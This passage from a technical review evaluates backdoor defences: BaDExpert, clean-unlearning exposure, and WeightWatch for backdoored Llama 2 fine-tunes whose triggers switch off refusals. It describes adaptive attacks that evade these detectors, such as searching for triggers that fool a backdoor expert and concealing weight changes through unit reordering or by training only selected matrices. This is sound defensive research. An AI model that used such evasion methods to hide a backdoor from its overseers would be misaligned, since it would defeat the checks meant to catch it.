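| 60% | 17.8% | 8.5% | 52% | 97.3% |
| 75% | 51.6% | 18.5% | 64% | 98.4% |
| 90% | 80.2% | 14.0% | 83% | 98.9% |
| 100% | 90.6% | 11.4% | 87% | 99.2% |

Weakening the trigger moderately helps the attacker. At three-quarters strength, 18.5% of attacks get past BaDExpert, compared with 11.4% at full strength, although AUROC barely changes. The higher rate is only slightly below the 20% limit that Xie and colleagues set for a successful defence. They conclude that a weaker trigger hardly helps, because attack success falls well before the detector becomes unusable. This is true at half strength, where AUROC falls to 94.4% but the attack works only 5% of the time even without a defence.

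Using a tiny trigger did not help the attacker much. BaDExpert reduced attack success from 88.5% to 14.4% when the trigger was four red pixels, and from 77.4% to 5.4% when it was a single red pixel.

### A different trigger at test time

The seventh attack is much more damaging. The attacker has the original model and can follow the published procedure to make their own backdoor expert. They then search for a new trigger that makes the original model choose the target class but keeps the expert's confidence low. They do not need the defender's expert, because Xie and colleagues found that the attacker's own worked about as well when both sides used the same configuration.

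They attacked two CIFAR-10 networks, one with a patch backdoor and one with a blended-image backdoor. For each network they ran eight versions of the search, varying the penalty on large triggers and the emphasis on evading the expert. These are the results with strong emphasis on evasion. Mask weight is the sum of the mask values over all pixels, as in Neural Cleanse.

| Penalty on trigger size | Patch: mask weight | Patch: attack success, no defence | Patch: AUROC | Blended: mask weight | Blended: attack success, no defence | Blended: AUROC |
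|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heaviest | 4.8 | 20.8% | 93.3% | 11.4 | 11.4% | 63.0% |
| Heavy | 16.6 | 61.8% | 80.7% | 32.6 | 72.7% | 61.1% |
| Light | 36.7 | 82.5% | 65.4% | 44.2 | 83.7% | 47.1% |
| Lightest | 59.8 | 94.5% | 57.2% | 59.1 | 96.7% | 36.4% |

In the worst case, the trigger works on the original model 96.7% of the time and the AUROC is 36.4%, so triggered inputs usually look less suspicious than clean ones. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a detector with that AUROC can catch at most 37% of triggered inputs. If the attack success rate and the AUROC describe the same pictures, at least 60% of attacks would succeed with BaDExpert in place. The same calculation gives a success rate of at least 37% for the patch network. Both success rates would be well above the 20% limit.

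The paper's main text makes this attack look much weaker. It reports an AUROC of 87.0%, the average of all eight searches on the patch network. Four of those searches put little emphasis on evasion, and their AUROCs were between 99.8% and 100%. The four in the table average 74.2%. An attacker who has the model can run all eight searches and keep the trigger that works best, so the failed searches don't protect the defender. The average attack success of 73.5% is misleading for the same reason, since the search with the lowest AUROC also had one of the highest success rates.

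The blended-image results appear only in the appendix. The average AUROC is 57.6%, not much better than chance, and AUROC is between 54.2% and 72.7% even when the attack puts little emphasis on evasion.

The appendix also misdescribes its table. In the table, attack success rises as the penalty on trigger size gets lighter, and AUROC falls in every series except the patch searches with weak emphasis on evasion, where it stays near 100%. The text says instead that a heavier penalty makes the attack more successful and harder to detect. More emphasis on evasion increased the mask weight in all eight comparisons. A larger mask weight means a less stealthy trigger by the paper's definition, but the text says the trigger becomes stealthier.

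### Does evasion cost stealth?

Xie and colleagues argue that an attacker who evades BaDExpert must accept a lower success rate or a more visible trigger. The patch results support this. The planted 3 × 3 patch has a mask weight of 9, while the trigger that best evaded BaDExpert had a weight of 59.8, more than six times as much.

In the blended-image attack, the planted trigger covers the whole picture at 20% opacity and has a mask weight of about 205. The most evasive trigger has a mask weight of 59.1, less than a third of that. Under the lightest size penalty, emphasizing evasion strongly rather than weakly lowered BaDExpert's AUROC from 54.2% to 36.4%, while mask weight rose only from 53.5 to 59.1 and attack success fell only from 97.2% to 96.7%.

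A weight of 59 is also small in absolute terms, at about 6% of the maximum of 1,024 for a 32 × 32 picture. It is equivalent to an opaque square a little under 8 pixels wide, or a pattern over the whole picture at about 6% opacity. One of the standard attacks on BaDExpert uses an 8 × 8 patch.

Mask weight is a crude measure of a trigger's visibility because it ignores the pattern's colours and how well they fit the picture. Judging visibility requires looking at the trigger itself. Visibility also matters only if a person sees the input. A passer-by might notice an odd sticker on a road sign, but a service that automatically classifies uploaded pictures may have nobody looking at them.

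### Planted triggers and adversarial patterns

These results could mean that BaDExpert misses some ways of activating a planted backdoor, or that the search produced patterns that no longer use the backdoor. Networks without a backdoor also have weaknesses that adversarial patterns can exploit to force a wrong answer. A backdoor expert keeps the planted behaviour, but there is no reason to expect it to respond to every adversarial pattern that fools the original model.

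The patch results suggest that the search moved away from the backdoor. With weak emphasis on evasion, three of the four triggers had a mask weight of about 5 and the fourth had 1.8, and BaDExpert detected them almost perfectly. These were probably versions of the planted patch, since Neural Cleanse also tends to reconstruct patches somewhat too small. With strong emphasis on evasion and the lightest size penalty, the mask weight rose to about 60, as one would expect if the search had switched from the backdoor to the network's ordinary weaknesses, which are harder to exploit.

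In the blended-image network, the planted trigger has a mask weight of 205, which is so large that a search with a penalty on size would probably find something else from the start. That would explain why detection was poor even when the search put little emphasis on evasion.

The AUROC of 36.4% suggests that the new triggers often fooled the auxiliary model as well, although the attack does not try to. If that model had given the triggers almost no confidence, their scores could not have been much above 2, and most clean pictures should score higher than that. An ordinary adversarial pattern could fool the auxiliary model, because fine-tuning on clean pictures does not remove a network's general weaknesses. A trigger could also fool it by activating the planted backdoor in a way that fine-tuning did not block.

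Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) give some evidence for such routes in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*. They repaired backdoored image classifiers with three methods, including fine-tuning. Even when a repair reduced the original trigger's success to the level of random guessing, other small changes to the images still produced the target class more than 90% of the time.

To tell whether these changes use the backdoor, they compute the difference between the network's average features on triggered and clean pictures, which they treat as the backdoor direction. If a new pattern also moves a picture's features along this direction, they take it as a sign that the pattern exploits the backdoor and is not an arbitrary adversarial shortcut.

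This test would be useful for the triggers that evade BaDExpert, but its results would be hard to interpret. Abad, Franch and colleagues define the backdoor region as all the features that the network's final layers assign to the target class, including those of genuine pictures from that class. They also find that moving features along the backdoor direction greatly raises the target class's score and hardly affects the others. Any pattern that pushes a picture towards the target class might therefore move its features partly in this direction, even in a network with no backdoor. In their tests, a standard adversarial attack aimed at the target class succeeded about as often as one guided by the backdoor direction, and could move the features in a similar way. Either adversarial attacks tend to find the backdoor, or the direction does not distinguish adversarial attacks from backdoor triggers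 very well.

A simpler check is to run the same search on a network trained without a backdoor, and on the backdoored network for classes the attacker did not target. If a mask weight of 59 is also enough in those searches, the planted backdoor contributes little. If they need much larger triggers, the evasive trigger probably uses the backdoor, which would mean BaDExpert has failed at the task it was built for. Xie and colleagues do not report this comparison.

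The answer would matter for judging the idea of extraction, but it matters less to someone relying on the detector, who gets a wrong label with no warning either way.

### What a fair test would need

The tests so far probably understate what an attacker could do. The tailored attack targets only the expert, although the auxiliary model also affects the decision, and it starts from ordinary patch and blended-image backdoors. An attacker who trained the model could design the backdoor to evade this extraction method. None of the seven attacks does this, so a full test would need to include one that does.

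The test may be too harsh because the attacker's copy of the expert had the same configuration as the defender's. That copy worked well, but a real defender could secretly choose a different learning rate or another scheme of wrong labels. Testing mismatched copies would show how much protection this secrecy gives. The defender should not rely on it heavily, since an attacker could search for a trigger that evades several versions of the expert at once.

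The most useful result would be the success rate of the best attack with the detector in place, at a fixed false-positive rate. Running other detectors on the same evasive triggers would show whether the problem is specific to BaDExpert, since a trigger chosen to evade a backdoor expert might still be easy for a method like STRIP to catch.

Ideally, other people would test a defence, because its designers may not find the best way to break it. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen published defences against adversarial examples that they examined, even though the original papers had tried to evaluate them with adaptive attacks. These were not backdoor defences, but the difficulty is much the same. Abad, Krček and colleagues found that designers had considered an adaptive attacker for only about 58% of the backdoor defences in their review. Xie and colleagues considered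 one for BaDExpert and published the results that count against their method.

Later comparisons do not settle whether BaDExpert withstands attacks designed to evade it. Abad, Krček and colleagues ran BaDExpert only against standard attacks. *TED++* (2025) compares its own method with TED, IBD-PSC, STRIP and SCALE-UP on attacks including TaCT, Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend, but does not include BaDExpert.

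## Expose Before You Defend: unlearning clean skill before running a detector

BaDExpert uses its extracted model in a new scoring rule. *Expose Before You Defend* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) instead runs an existing detector on the extracted model in place of the suspect network. The defender first suppresses the network's normal skill, leaving an "exposed model", and then runs STRIP or Neural Cleanse on it. BaDExpert suppresses the normal skill by fine-tuning on wrong labels, which mostly spares the backdoor. *Expose Before You Defend* keeps the correct labels and trains the network to avoid predicting them.

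### The first half of a repair

This technique, clean unlearning, comes from a repair method by Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*. Their defender has 500 clean CIFAR-10 pictures, 1% of the training set, and looks for weights θ that achieve

max_θ E[ℓ(f(x; θ), y)]

where ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, averaged over clean pictures x with correct labels y. Clean unlearning raises this loss in small steps and stops when accuracy on the 500 pictures falls to 10%, the level of random guessing among ten classes. This took between 5 and 15 passes through the pictures.

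To finish the repair, the defender freezes the unlearned weights and gives each filter (a set of weights that responds to one feature) a multiplier between 0 and 1. The defender then trains only the multipliers on the same pictures to restore accuracy. Filters involved in the backdoor tend to get low multipliers, and the defender removes those filters from the original network. Against a patch attack, removing 41 neurons cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 0.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.4% to 92.2%.

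The defender has to stop unlearning in time. Going from 10 passes to 15 did not weaken the attacks further, but substantially lowered the repaired network's clean accuracy in four of five cases. Li, Lyu and colleagues suspect that the gradients explode, since nothing limits how high the loss can go.

Expose Before You Defend also tests STRIP on the half-finished, unlearned model. It reports only that the average entropy gap between clean and triggered images is wider, at nearly 0.2, which does not measure how many triggered inputs a detector would catch.

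### Capping the loss

Li, Huang and colleagues add a cap γ to stop the loss from exploding. Their objective is

max_θc E| ℓ(f(x; θ), y) − γ |

where θc stands for the weights behind the normal skill. The defender cannot tell which weights those are, so in practice the steps change all of them.

The formula printed in "Expose Before You Defend" maximises the distance between the loss and γ, which is set to 40. A well-trained network starts with a loss near zero, so maximising this distance would lower the loss further and improve the clean skill that the method is meant to remove. The intended formula presumably minimises the distance, which would raise the loss to 40 and hold it there. The paper's appendix describes a simpler procedure, which raises the loss and stops once clean accuracy falls below 10% or the loss exceeds 40.

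The cap is very loose. A model that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3. At a loss of 40, the correct label typically gets a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, so the accuracy limit will probably stop the process first.

Li, Huang and colleagues compare clean unlearning with three other ways to expose a backdoor, each using the same 500 pictures:

- Confusion fine-tuning trains the network on random labels for up to 20 passes.
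- Pruning switches off the neurons that respond most to clean pictures.
- Adversarial weight perturbation multiplies weights by 1 + δ, choosing δ to raise the loss on clean pictures.

Confusion fine-tuning resembles BaDExpert's extraction, but it uses a quarter as many images and may make many more passes over them. Its results are therefore weak evidence about BaDExpert, which Li, Huang and colleagues do not test. For pruning, they looked for a setting that kept attack success at 90% or more while clean accuracy fell to about 30%. A real defender could not choose the setting this way, because they have no triggered inputs with which to measure attack success.

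### The exposure score

To compare the four techniques, Li, Huang and colleagues average attack success (ASR) and clean accuracy (CA) over the first few passes and compute

exposure score = (mean ASR − mean CA) / mean ASR

A backdoored network with 92% clean accuracy and 100% attack success scores 0.08 before any treatment. If clean accuracy falls to 20% and attack success stays at 100%, the score rises to 0.80. The table gives averages over ten attacks on CIFAR-10, along with STRIP's average AUROC on the resulting models.

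| Model given to STRIP | Exposure score | AUROC of STRIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.07 | 53.9% |
| Pruning | 0.64 | 70.5% |
| Confusion fine-tuning | 0.76 | 87.9% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 0.88 | 89.6% |
| Clean unlearning | 0.92 | 90.9% |

A model can score well even after losing its backdoor, which is a serious flaw in the score. Suppose a network no longer responds to the trigger and labels every picture "aeroplane", the target class in these tests. It classifies a tenth of the clean pictures correctly, and every triggered picture counts as a successful attack, so it scores 0.90. Ruling this out requires knowing how often the exposed model assigns clean pictures from other classes to the target class.

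Li, Huang and colleagues describe predicting the target class for any input as a basic property of exposed models. Li, Lyu and colleagues used this property to identify the target class, and were right every time for all ten attacks they tried.

The mathematics of clean unlearning suggests why this might happen. For one picture, a step that raises the cross-entropy loss pushes up the output for each wrong class in proportion to the probability that class already has, so the most probable wrong class gains the most. A backdoored network has a strong route to its target class, which could make that class the most probable wrong one early on. BaDExpert's shifted labels do not have this effect, because they push the pictures of each class towards a different wrong class.

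But the same process could produce a winning class in a network without a backdoor, and neither group reports which class a clean network predicts after unlearning. Every attack also targeted class 0, so the tests cannot show whether the winning class would change with the attacker's target.

This may also partly explain why the results differ from SEAM's, where attack success collapsed along with clean accuracy. SEAM's random labels favour no class, so a network that has forgotten everything has a low attack success rate, whereas a network that has forgotten just as much through clean unlearning could still have a rate of 100%. STRIP's results are better evidence that some of the backdoor survives, because STRIP can only separate triggered pictures from clean ones if the exposed model treats them differently.

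### STRIP on the exposed model

These are the AUROCs for each attack:

| Trigger | Original network | After confusion fine-tuning | After clean unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pixel | 48.3% | 81.1% | 91.6% |
| Patch (BadNets) | 66.5% | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Trojan | 47.0% | 98.8% | 95.1% |
| Blended image | 33.7% | 79.9% | 90.0% |
| Faint stripes (SIG) | 28.7% | 89.9% | 81.3% |
| Adversarial noise (Adv) | 97.8% | 91.2% | 92.9% |
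| Smooth pattern (Smooth) | 47.4% | 94.5% | 94.1% |
| Photo filter (Nash) | 40.9% | 76.1% | 85.6% |
| Input-specific (Dynamic) | 74.7% | 88.0% | 97.2% |
| Warping (WaNet) | 54.0% | 80.4% | 83.4% |

Clean unlearning helps against nine of the ten attacks, though results are weakest for faint stripes and warping. It makes STRIP worse against Adv. The paper's text gives the Trojan result as 99.99%, but its tables give 95.12%.

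Clean unlearning beats the other techniques on average, but confusion fine-tuning does better against four attacks, including the stripes. Confusion fine-tuning's exposure score on the stripes was only 0.72, against 0.91 for clean unlearning, so a higher exposure score does not guarantee better detection.

STRIP was also unusually weak to begin with. Its AUROC against the patch is 66.5% here, compared with more than 93% in the tests by Hou and colleagues and by Xie and colleagues. This low starting point may explain much of the 32-point gain against this attack.

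All the attacks poisoned 8% or 10% of the training data, while several attacks in BaDExpert's tests poisoned only 0.3%. Li, Lyu and colleagues found that their repair worked less well at low poisoning rates. Against a patch attack, the repaired network kept 92.2% clean accuracy when 10% of the data was poisoned, 84.8% at 1%, and only 56.3% at 0.5% (250 pictures). They think a weakly planted backdoor is harder to tell apart from normal features. If so, unlearning clean skill could also damage the backdoor, but Li, Huang and colleagues do not test STRIP at these rates.

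### Which entropy is suspicious?

STRIP blends other pictures into an input and normally rejects the input if the network's predictions have low entropy, because a strong trigger keeps the network confident despite the blending. In discussing their results, Li, Huang and colleagues say that exposing the backdoor widens the entropy gap between clean and triggered inputs. But when they introduce the method, they say that an input with higher entropy on the exposed model is more likely to be triggered.

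A defender has to choose one of these before seeing an attack, and the wrong choice would turn an AUROC of 90.9% into 9.1%. Clean images alone can't show which choice is right, because an exposed model may be unsure about them, which gives high entropy, or confidently wrong, which gives low entropy. The appendix describes another measure, the relative entropy between the model's outputs on clean and triggered examples, but it compares two groups and can't score a single input.

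The direction of the rule also matters for the comparison with ordinary STRIP. STRIP's AUROC against faint stripes is 28.7%, well below chance, so reversing its rule would give 71.3% without any unlearning. Clean unlearning reaches 81.3%, which is 53 points above the usual rule but 10 above the reversed one. However, a defender would have to know in advance to reverse the rule.

### The missing false-positive rate

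Li, Huang and colleagues don't report a false-positive rate for their detector in the main text or the appendix. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a detector with an AUROC of 90.9% could catch anywhere between none and about 92% of the triggered inputs.

A simple model gives a more concrete idea. If the scores of clean and triggered inputs followed two normal curves of equal width, these AUROCs would correspond to the following catch rates:

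| AUROC | Triggered inputs caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 90.9% (average) | 33% |
| 83.4% (warping) | 17% |
| 81.3% (faint stripes) | 14% |

Real scores may not follow normal curves, so the true rates could be better or worse. Still, even after the improvement from 53.9% to 90.9%, the detector could miss most attacks if the defender can tolerate few false alarms.

In a related method, Yan and You (2026), in *Backdoor poisoned sample detection via reverse forgetting*, make a poisoned model forget clean examples while strengthening what it has learned from suspicious ones, then use entropy to separate poisoned examples from clean ones. Over four attacks, the method caught an average of 99.28% of poisoned examples at a false-positive rate of 0.06%. It looks for poisoned examples in training data, so these figures do not apply to test-time detection. *Reverse Backdoor Distillation*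 (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) addresses detecting attacks at test time.

### False alarms in the target class

If an exposed model really predicts the target class for any input, it would work poorly with an agreement rule, which rejects an input when the original and extracted models predict the same class. When the target class is "aeroplane", the rule rejects exactly those inputs that the original network labels "aeroplane". It catches every successful attack, but also rejects every genuine aeroplane that the original network classifies correctly. These aeroplanes would make up almost all of the false positives, and the overall false-positive rate would be about 10%.

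Li, Huang and colleagues do not test an agreement rule, so this is an inference from the property they describe. A high AUROC can also mean little. With an average attack success rate of 98.9%, rejecting every input the model labels "aeroplane" would have an AUROC of about 94%, better than STRIP's average on the exposed models.

Using the exposed model's confidence could reduce the false alarms but leave them concentrated in the target class. As with BaDExpert, an overall false-positive rate of 1% across ten equally common classes could still mean rejecting up to 10% of the target class. If a road-sign classifier's backdoor targets speed limits, the detector could reject one genuine speed-limit sign in ten. A defender can check for this by measuring the false-positive rate separately for each class.

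Judging by the exposure scores, the problem would probably vary between attacks. Clean unlearning scored 0.99 on three of them, which implies an average clean accuracy of about 1%. A model that labelled everything an aeroplane would get 10%, so these exposed models must have mislabelled most real aeroplanes. An agreement rule would then accept most of those aeroplanes. STRIP doesn't compare labels, so its false alarms need not be concentrated in the target class either.

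### Neural Cleanse on the exposed model

Neural Cleanse normally runs a separate trigger search for each class. If the exposed model reveals the target class, the defender needs only one search. For the face recogniser with 1,283 people, that would cut the search time from hours to seconds.

Li, Huang and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse detected each of the ten attacks 100% of the time when they ran it on models exposed by clean unlearning. On the original networks, its detection rates ranged from 10% to 90%. They list the average of those rates as 68%, but the ten figures average 52%. In the earlier tests by Li, Lyu and colleagues, the search identified the target class 98.5% of the time on unlearned models, and reading the class directly from the model's predictions was slightly more accurate.

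The search should also fail to recover a trigger if the exposed model predicts the target class for every input. Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest change that forces a class, and here no change is needed, so it would return an empty mask and flag the class as suspicious. It could also flag a clean network if unlearning leaves that network favouring one class.

In both groups' results, the patterns recovered from the exposed models look more like the real triggers than those recovered from the original networks, so the exposed models must respond at least somewhat to the trigger. But both groups judge the likeness by eye, and neither uses the patterns to build the neuron filter that Wang, Yao and colleagues ran on incoming inputs.

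### Text classifiers

Li, Huang and colleagues also applied clean unlearning to BERT, a language model they had trained to classify text. On two sets of film reviews, accuracy fell sharply but attack success barely changed for four attacks, most of which insert words as triggers. They then repaired the text models but did not screen inputs. After repair, average attack success was between 17% and 24% on four text datasets, compared with less than 2% on CIFAR-10.

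The film reviews have only two classes, positive and negative, which makes the high attack success hard to interpret. If the target class is "positive", the attacker adds the trigger to negative reviews. A model trained to get clean reviews wrong will call a negative review positive with or without the trigger.

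## WeightWatch: reading a language model's backdoor from its weight changes

A text classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so a defender can examine each label as a possible target. A chatbot can write anything, and its backdoor may have no fixed output. The attacks in this section plant a trigger that stops the model from refusing harmful requests. Its output then depends on the request, which might be for fake news or malicious code. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probe before You Talk* that ordinary trigger inversion fails here because it needs a target output to guide its search for the trigger.

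The defender also rarely sees the training data. By July 2025, people had published more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of the open model Llama 2 7B, and publishers of open models often keep their full training data private. A defender could instead search the network's activations for signs of a backdoor, but this tends to require triggered examples. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) tried principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which activations vary. It separated triggered prompts from the rest when the data included 313 triggered prompts, but not when it included ten.

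WeightWatch finds its directions in the weights. Like BaDExpert, it compares the suspect model with a second model, but here the second is the base model from which the suspect was fine-tuned.

### Singular vectors of a weight change

A weight matrix W turns an input vector a into the output Wa. If fine-tuning changes W_base into W_post, the output for the same input changes by ΔW·a, where ΔW = W_post − W_base. Singular value decomposition splits this change into pieces, ordered from largest to smallest:

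ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to inputs that point along v and adds output along u. The singular value σ gives the strength of the effect. The vectors u are the left singular vectors, and all have length 1. For example:

| | W_base | W_post | ΔW |
|---|---|---|---|
| First row | 1, 2 | 7, 2.8 | 6, 0.8 |
| Second row | 0, 1 | 8, 0.4 | 8, −0.6 |

The weight change maps the input (1, 0) to (6, 8), which has length 10, and the input (0, 1) to (0.8, −0.6), which has length 1. The singular values are therefore 10 and 1, and the top left singular vector is (0.6, 0.8). Fine-tuning has mainly changed this layer's output along that direction.

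WeightWatch measures how closely an activation a points along u, using the cosine similarity (a·u)/‖a‖, which runs from −1 to 1. Suppose the similarity with u = (0.6, 0.8) stays between −0.4 and 0.5 in ordinary conversations. An activation of (4, −2) has a similarity of 0.18, so it passes. An activation of (5, 5) has a similarity of 0.99, which is outside this range, so WeightWatch flags the input.

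Zhong and Raghunathan give an argument for why a backdoor might dominate the weight change. If training repeatedly feeds a layer the same vector v, each gradient step changes the weight matrix by a multiple of gvᵀ, where g depends on the error at that step. Any number of these changes add up to a rank-one matrix, with v on the right and a weighted sum of the g's on the left. A trigger is roughly this kind of repeated input. Real training data also contains many other inputs, so a concentrated change is plausible but not guaranteed.

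### Setting the normal range

Language models of this type keep a running vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), and every layer adds to it. Two matrices in each layer do the adding, one at the end of the attention block and one at the end of the feed-forward block. WeightWatch works as follows:

1. Subtract the base model's version of each of these matrices from the fine-tuned version.
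2. Keep the top 20 left singular vectors of each difference, which makes 40 directions per layer. Ignore the last three layers, where the measurements are less stable numerically.
3. Run ordinary conversations through the fine-tuned model. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity at any token, with separate ranges for the user's tokens and the model's.
4. Flag a new conversation if any token falls more than 0.01 outside the range for any direction.

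Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, so this gives 1,160 directions, and an unusual value in any one of them causes a false alarm. Zhong and Raghunathan prove that the false-positive rate over t directions is at most 2t/n. This is because a new clean conversation from the same distribution as the n − 1 already seen has a 1/n chance of setting a new high in a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting a new low.

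With 1,160 directions and 45,000 conversations, the limit is about 5%, or 10% counting the separate ranges for user and model. The measured rates are much lower, probably because an unusual conversation tends to set new highs or lows in many directions at once.

The published algorithm also widens the range to include each value it flags. This could let through a second input with the same trigger, though it makes sense for inputs that are new but harmless. Zhong and Raghunathan report how often WeightWatch catches a trigger "on first sight". A defender would do better to freeze the range after calibration, or to widen it only after a person has checked the flagged input.

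### The backdoor experiments

Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on 55 backdoored versions of Llama 2 7B. Five came from a public benchmark, whose creators had used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that restricts the weight change to a few directions. Another five came from a competition and got their backdoors from reinforcement learning on poisoned human feedback. Zhong and Raghunathan made the other 45 by full fine-tuning. They did nine training runs, each with its own trigger, and saved five checkpoints per run.

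The researchers used 50,000 conversations for the normal range, two-thirds from WildChat (real exchanges with ChatGPT) and the rest from UltraChat (AI-generated dialogues). They held back a tenth to measure false positives, which they also measured on multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark.

| Fine-tuning | Trigger | Models | Triggered inputs flagged before reply | Flagged by end of reply | False positives, conversations | False positives, exam questions |
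|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One made-up word | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.36% | 0.33% |
| LoRA | Three words, all required | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.38% | 0.20% |
| LoRA | Any one of three words | 1 | 27.3% | 66.7% | 0.24% | 0.33% |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.42% | 0.39% |
| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 1 | 97.0% | 100% | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| Full | One made-up word | 15 | 100% | 100% | 0.56% | 0.12% |
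| Full | Two made-up words, both required | 15 | 100% | 100% | 0.59% | 0.10% |
| Full | Either of two made-up words | 15 | 93.1% | 93.3% | 0.60% | 0.07% |
| Reinforcement learning | One string | 5 | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% | 0.26% |

These are strong results at low false-positive rates. In the full fine-tuning runs, the models learned the backdoor around step 250, and WeightWatch flagged every triggered input in all 27 checkpoints saved after that. The misses in the "either of two" row all come from earlier checkpoints. On a third collection of conversations, LMSYS-Chat, the false-positive rate averaged about 0.4% for the full fine-tunes, but it rose for most of the competition models, reaching 1.3% for one.

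The exception is the LoRA model with three alternative trigger words. In their introduction, Zhong and Raghunathan claim that WeightWatch flags 93% to 100% of completions across all nine set-ups, but their table gives 66.7% for this one. They attribute the low figure to two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in the calibration conversations and so widen the normal range. Common words explain only part of the low figure, however. When they retrained the model with three made-up words, the share flagged before the reply rose from 27% to 53%, but the share flagged by the end of the reply rose only from 67% to 70%.

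The quality of the attacker's training data also seems to matter. In an earlier version, Zhong and Raghunathan fully fine-tuned their models on the benchmark's small and uneven dataset, which made the models' replies incoherent. WeightWatch then flagged only 56% of triggered completions when the trigger needed two phrases, and 73% when either phrase was enough. Both figures rose sharply once they built cleaner data. An attacker probably wouldn't release an incoherent model, but the difference shows that detection depends on how someone trained the backdoor as well as on the trigger.

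Using the size of the activation change worked much worse than using its direction. For the five competition models, Zhong and Raghunathan measured how far each prompt's activations moved between the base and fine-tuned models, and flagged the prompts whose activations moved most. At a false-positive rate of about 2%, this caught 97% of triggered prompts in one model but only 11.5% in another. It also flagged between 39% and 85% of harmful prompts without a trigger, because fine-tuning had changed how the models handle all harmful requests. Using separate directions can distinguish that change from the backdoor.

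### What the directions capture

If the top directions represent what a model learned in fine-tuning, they should also pick up behaviour unrelated to backdoors. Zhong and Raghunathan tested this on three models whose developers had trained them to suppress certain knowledge or harmful content. WeightWatch flagged 95.4% of queries about the suppressed content in one model, 91.0% in another and 36.2% in the third, with false-positive rates of at most 1.8% on ordinary conversations.

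Removing the part of the third model's activations that lay along the flagged directions restored 77% of the score the model had lost on a biology test. This is better evidence than detection alone, because it shows that the directions help produce the learned behaviour. The same intervention didn't bring back accurate knowledge in the model that WeightWatch detected 91.0% of the time.

In separate work, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) took the top four directions from each of the same kinds of matrices in backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B and estimated which words each direction makes the model more likely to produce. In 11 of 12 settings, a word describing the backdoor's effect appeared among the first ten words. For a model that mentions whales when its trigger appears, a whale-related word came first. They used the directions to describe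 the backdoor and did not test WeightWatch as an input filter.

### Conditions for the method to work

WeightWatch needs a trustworthy copy of the base model from which fine-tuning started. If that model already contains the backdoor, subtracting its weights removes most of the evidence, because the two models share it. Without such a model, the defender could decompose the fine-tuned weights directly, but this is unreliable. When Zhong and Raghunathan tried it on the competition models at a false-positive rate of about 10%, it caught every triggered input in two of them, under half in two others and 7% in the last.

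The backdoor must also change some matrix enough to appear among its top 20 directions. LoRA makes this easy. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, the benchmark's recipe limits the change in each matrix to eight directions, so the top 20 should include all of it. If so, the poor result with three alternative trigger words must have occurred because the triggered activations stayed within the normal range, not because directions were missing. Full fine-tuning can spread a change over thousands of directions, so a weak backdoor could fall below the cut-off, although none of the mature backdoors in these tests did.

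The attacker may also choose where to put the change. WeightWatch examines only the matrices that add to the running vector. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that an attacker could hide a backdoor from weight comparisons of this kind by training only the matrices that read from that vector, or by reordering the network's hidden units, which leaves its behaviour unchanged but makes the weight difference large in every direction. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that WeightWatch is not robust to an attacker who knows about it, and suggest that a defender could spot reordering from the unusually large difference. The defender would still not know which inputs to reject.

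### Telling a backdoor from a harmless new skill

Fine-tuning usually teaches a model many harmless things, and these appear among the top directions too. In popular instruction-tuned models, Zhong and Raghunathan found directions associated with emoji, mathematics and prompts for an image generator. Some of the change may not reflect the training data. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) took two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model and, for each, ranked every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the weight change acts on it. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.78, so much of what they measured came from the base model. Khilar studied the matrices that read from the running vector, so the correlation may differ for the matrices WeightWatch uses.

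WeightWatch in effect separates common behaviour from rare behaviour, and has no test for harm. It relies on ordinary users exercising the harmless skills during calibration, which widens the normal range to include those skills, and on the trigger being rare enough to stay outside that range. If someone fine-tunes a model on medieval Latin and nobody uses Latin during calibration, the first Latin question may set off an alarm.

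The opposite error, missing a trigger, is more dangerous, and it can happen when the trigger is an ordinary topic. One of the backdoors that Petrowitsch and colleagues built makes the model mention whales whenever a prompt concerns classical music. Some calibration conversations will be about classical music, and these would widen the range to cover the trigger. The detector would then probably miss it, as it may have missed "2024" and "OpenAI".

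WeightWatch may also flag a phrase that the model has only learned to recognise. At step 100 of the full fine-tuning runs, well before the backdoor took hold, it already flagged every triggered input in six of the nine runs and at least 70% in the others. Running WeightWatch on a control model trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers would show how many of its detections depend on the backdoor itself. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained such controls for their own comparison. In the LoRA version of a backdoor that switches off refusals, refusal words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model, so those words showed only that fine-tuning had affected refusals.

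A defender with labelled examples can learn to tell harmless weight changes from malicious ones. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, trained a classifier on statistics of the weight changes in benign and poisoned LoRA models, and it classified unseen ones with 100% accuracy. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) instead gave a language model a one-page summary of each change. The language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored full fine-tunes at a false-positive rate of 2.2%, but found no backdoor in a LoRA model. Both methods check models rather than inputs. Attackers can also evade weight classifiers. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes a classifier, PEFTGuard, that was nearly perfect on its own benchmark but detected none of the LoRA models from an attack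 that blends clean and poisoned weights.

### BEAT: watching for a change in refusals

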